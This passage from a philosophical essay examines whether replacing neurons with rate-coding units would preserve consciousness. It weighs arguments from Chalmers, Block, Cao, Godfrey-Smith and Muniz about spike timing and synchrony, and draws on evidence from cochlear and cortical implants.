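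This works because the pattern stays the same while the material changes, but replacing neurons with rate units changes the pattern itself. Phase locking weakens a little with each replacement, and weak synchrony looks more like a different pattern than a borderline case of the old one. So a synchrony theorist would find it harder than Mogensen does to avoid saying that experience fades.

### Whether an exact replacement is possible

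Block's doubts about functional duplicates go back to the 1970s. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block charged functionalism with "liberalism", which means ascribing minds to things that don't have them. Functionalists had made the same charge against behaviourists. In his best-known example, the people of China are organised to carry out the functions of a brain's neurons, and it seems bizarre that this would give rise to a further mind.

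Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 100 billion neurons produce a mind, so intuition is a poor guide. He also extends the replacement series to Block's case by swapping each neuron for a tiny person who does the same job. This reply would not show that a population had a mind if its members passed on only average firing rates, because such rate units could match a brain only if spike timing made no difference to the brain.

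Cao objects that an exact replacement may need to be made of much the same material as a neuron. Besides sending spikes, neurons release chemicals that diffuse to cells they aren't directly connected to, and they respond to signals from non-neuronal cells called glia. Their metabolism is also closely tied to their signalling. The functional unit may sometimes be a single dendrite that releases transmitter locally without affecting the cell body. A chip that reproduced spike timing perfectly would still leave out these processes.

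As Cao points out, this is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation. Chalmers made the same reply in 1995 to people who doubted that silicon could do a neuron's work. But if Cao is right, no practical emulation will share that organisation, so the replacement arguments won't show that one is conscious.

Godfrey-Smith goes further and rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. Two systems can be more or less alike in function, and timing is the simplest example. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy differs slightly in what it does, and perhaps in what it experiences. These differences add up as the surgeons replace more neurons, so experience could change or fade along with them. He does not think the noise reply solves this, because noise is part of how a living neuron works, and neurons keep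 changing with use.

He is probably right that no replacement is exact, but the fading argument does not need one that is. If a millisecond's difference never changes anything Joe says, it would still be strange for him to lose much of his experience. Small differences in function could plausibly produce small differences in experience, but the rate unit's effects on its targets are not small.

### Spike patterns and reportable consciousness

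In *Spike-Pattern Sufficiency for Manifest Consciousness*, Muniz tries to show directly that reproducing the spikes is enough. Muniz's first premise is that conscious states help to cause behaviour, including reports such as "I am in pain". The second is that everything in the brain that affects behaviour does so by changing which neurons spike and when. Muniz concludes that the pattern of spikes in the period leading up to a report fixes the person's "manifest" consciousness, the part that can affect behaviour.

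Muniz proposes a strict standard for copying the pattern, under which every spike in the copy must fall within about 0.15 ms of the original. This is the finest repeatable precision that Muniz knows of in any nervous system, and it comes from insects. The rate unit can move a spike several hundred times further than that, so the principle doesn't show that the unit preserves consciousness. It doesn't show that the unit removes consciousness either, because Muniz deliberately leaves open whether the important features of the pattern are exact times, order, synchrony or average rates.

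The second premise is well supported, since nobody has found a way to change someone's behaviour without changing their spikes. But it isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because different causes can have the same effect. Two brains might produce identical spikes and identical reports by different means and have different experiences. Muniz answers that a difference which can never affect behaviour isn't manifest. That protects the principle, but then identical spikes guarantee identical reports and not necessarily identical experience.

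In Tononi's brain with blocked synapses, the electrodes would also drive the neurons that control speech, so the brain would produce the words "I am in pain". Muniz's principle implies that this brain is conscious. But the electrodes caused these words, so the words give no reason to think that pain did. *A falsifiable causal argument for substrate independence*, a shorter version of the argument, places more emphasis on replacements having the right effects for any given inputs. That condition excludes the electrodes and brings the argument close to Chalmers's.

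### What prostheses show

Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerves of deaf people, already replace natural spike timing with something cruder. The implant's processor divides sound into frequency bands, tracks how the strength of each band rises and falls, and uses this to set the strength of regular electrical pulses. Most designs discard the finer timing of the sound wave. Users clearly have conscious experiences of sound. Many understand speech well in quiet surroundings, but they often struggle with melody and with voices in a noisy room.

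A cochlear implant differs from the rate units described above, however, because it follows changes in loudness that last only a few milliseconds, far less than 100 ms. Each pulse also makes many nerve fibres fire almost together, so the device adds artificial synchrony while removing natural timing. Lost timing may not explain the difficulty with melody either, because the implant has few electrodes and the current from each one spreads to many fibres.

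Muniz describes implants that stimulate the brain directly. Fernández and colleagues (2021) used 96 electrodes in the visual cortex to produce spots of light at particular places in a person's field of view, without imitating the eye's normal signals. Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, with patterns based on the patients' own neural activity. Memory improved even though the researchers grouped the recorded activity into 50 ms periods, each covering two full cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm.

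Timing mattered more in an experiment by Siegle and Wilson (2014), who used light to stimulate the hippocampus at chosen points in the theta rhythm. The stimulation improved spatial memory, although its timing jittered by about 7 ms. By the formula used earlier, this jitter preserves 94% of the phase locking to an 8 Hz theta rhythm but only 19% to a 40 Hz gamma rhythm. The benefit therefore probably depended on theta timing rather than precise gamma timing.

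These results show that coarse or unnatural timing at one stage is compatible with useful function and, for the sensory implants, with experience. They don't show that a brain can do without synchrony, because each device sends signals into a living brain whose own circuits can still synchronise, and none replaces a cortical area with units that carry only rates. Muniz also notes that the researchers did not systematically ask people what their experiences were like.

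A closer test would use Chalmers's switch to alternate between a cortical circuit and a set of rate units. Chalmers saw no point in trying the switch with perfect duplicates, because the person would certainly report no change. With rate units, nobody knows what the person would say. If they reported that objects looked fragmented or colours dimmed, timing would matter to function, and a rate-based emulation would need a substitute for it. If they reported no change, even when viewing crowded scenes, the synchrony theorist would have to explain why losing synchrony hadn't affected their reports.
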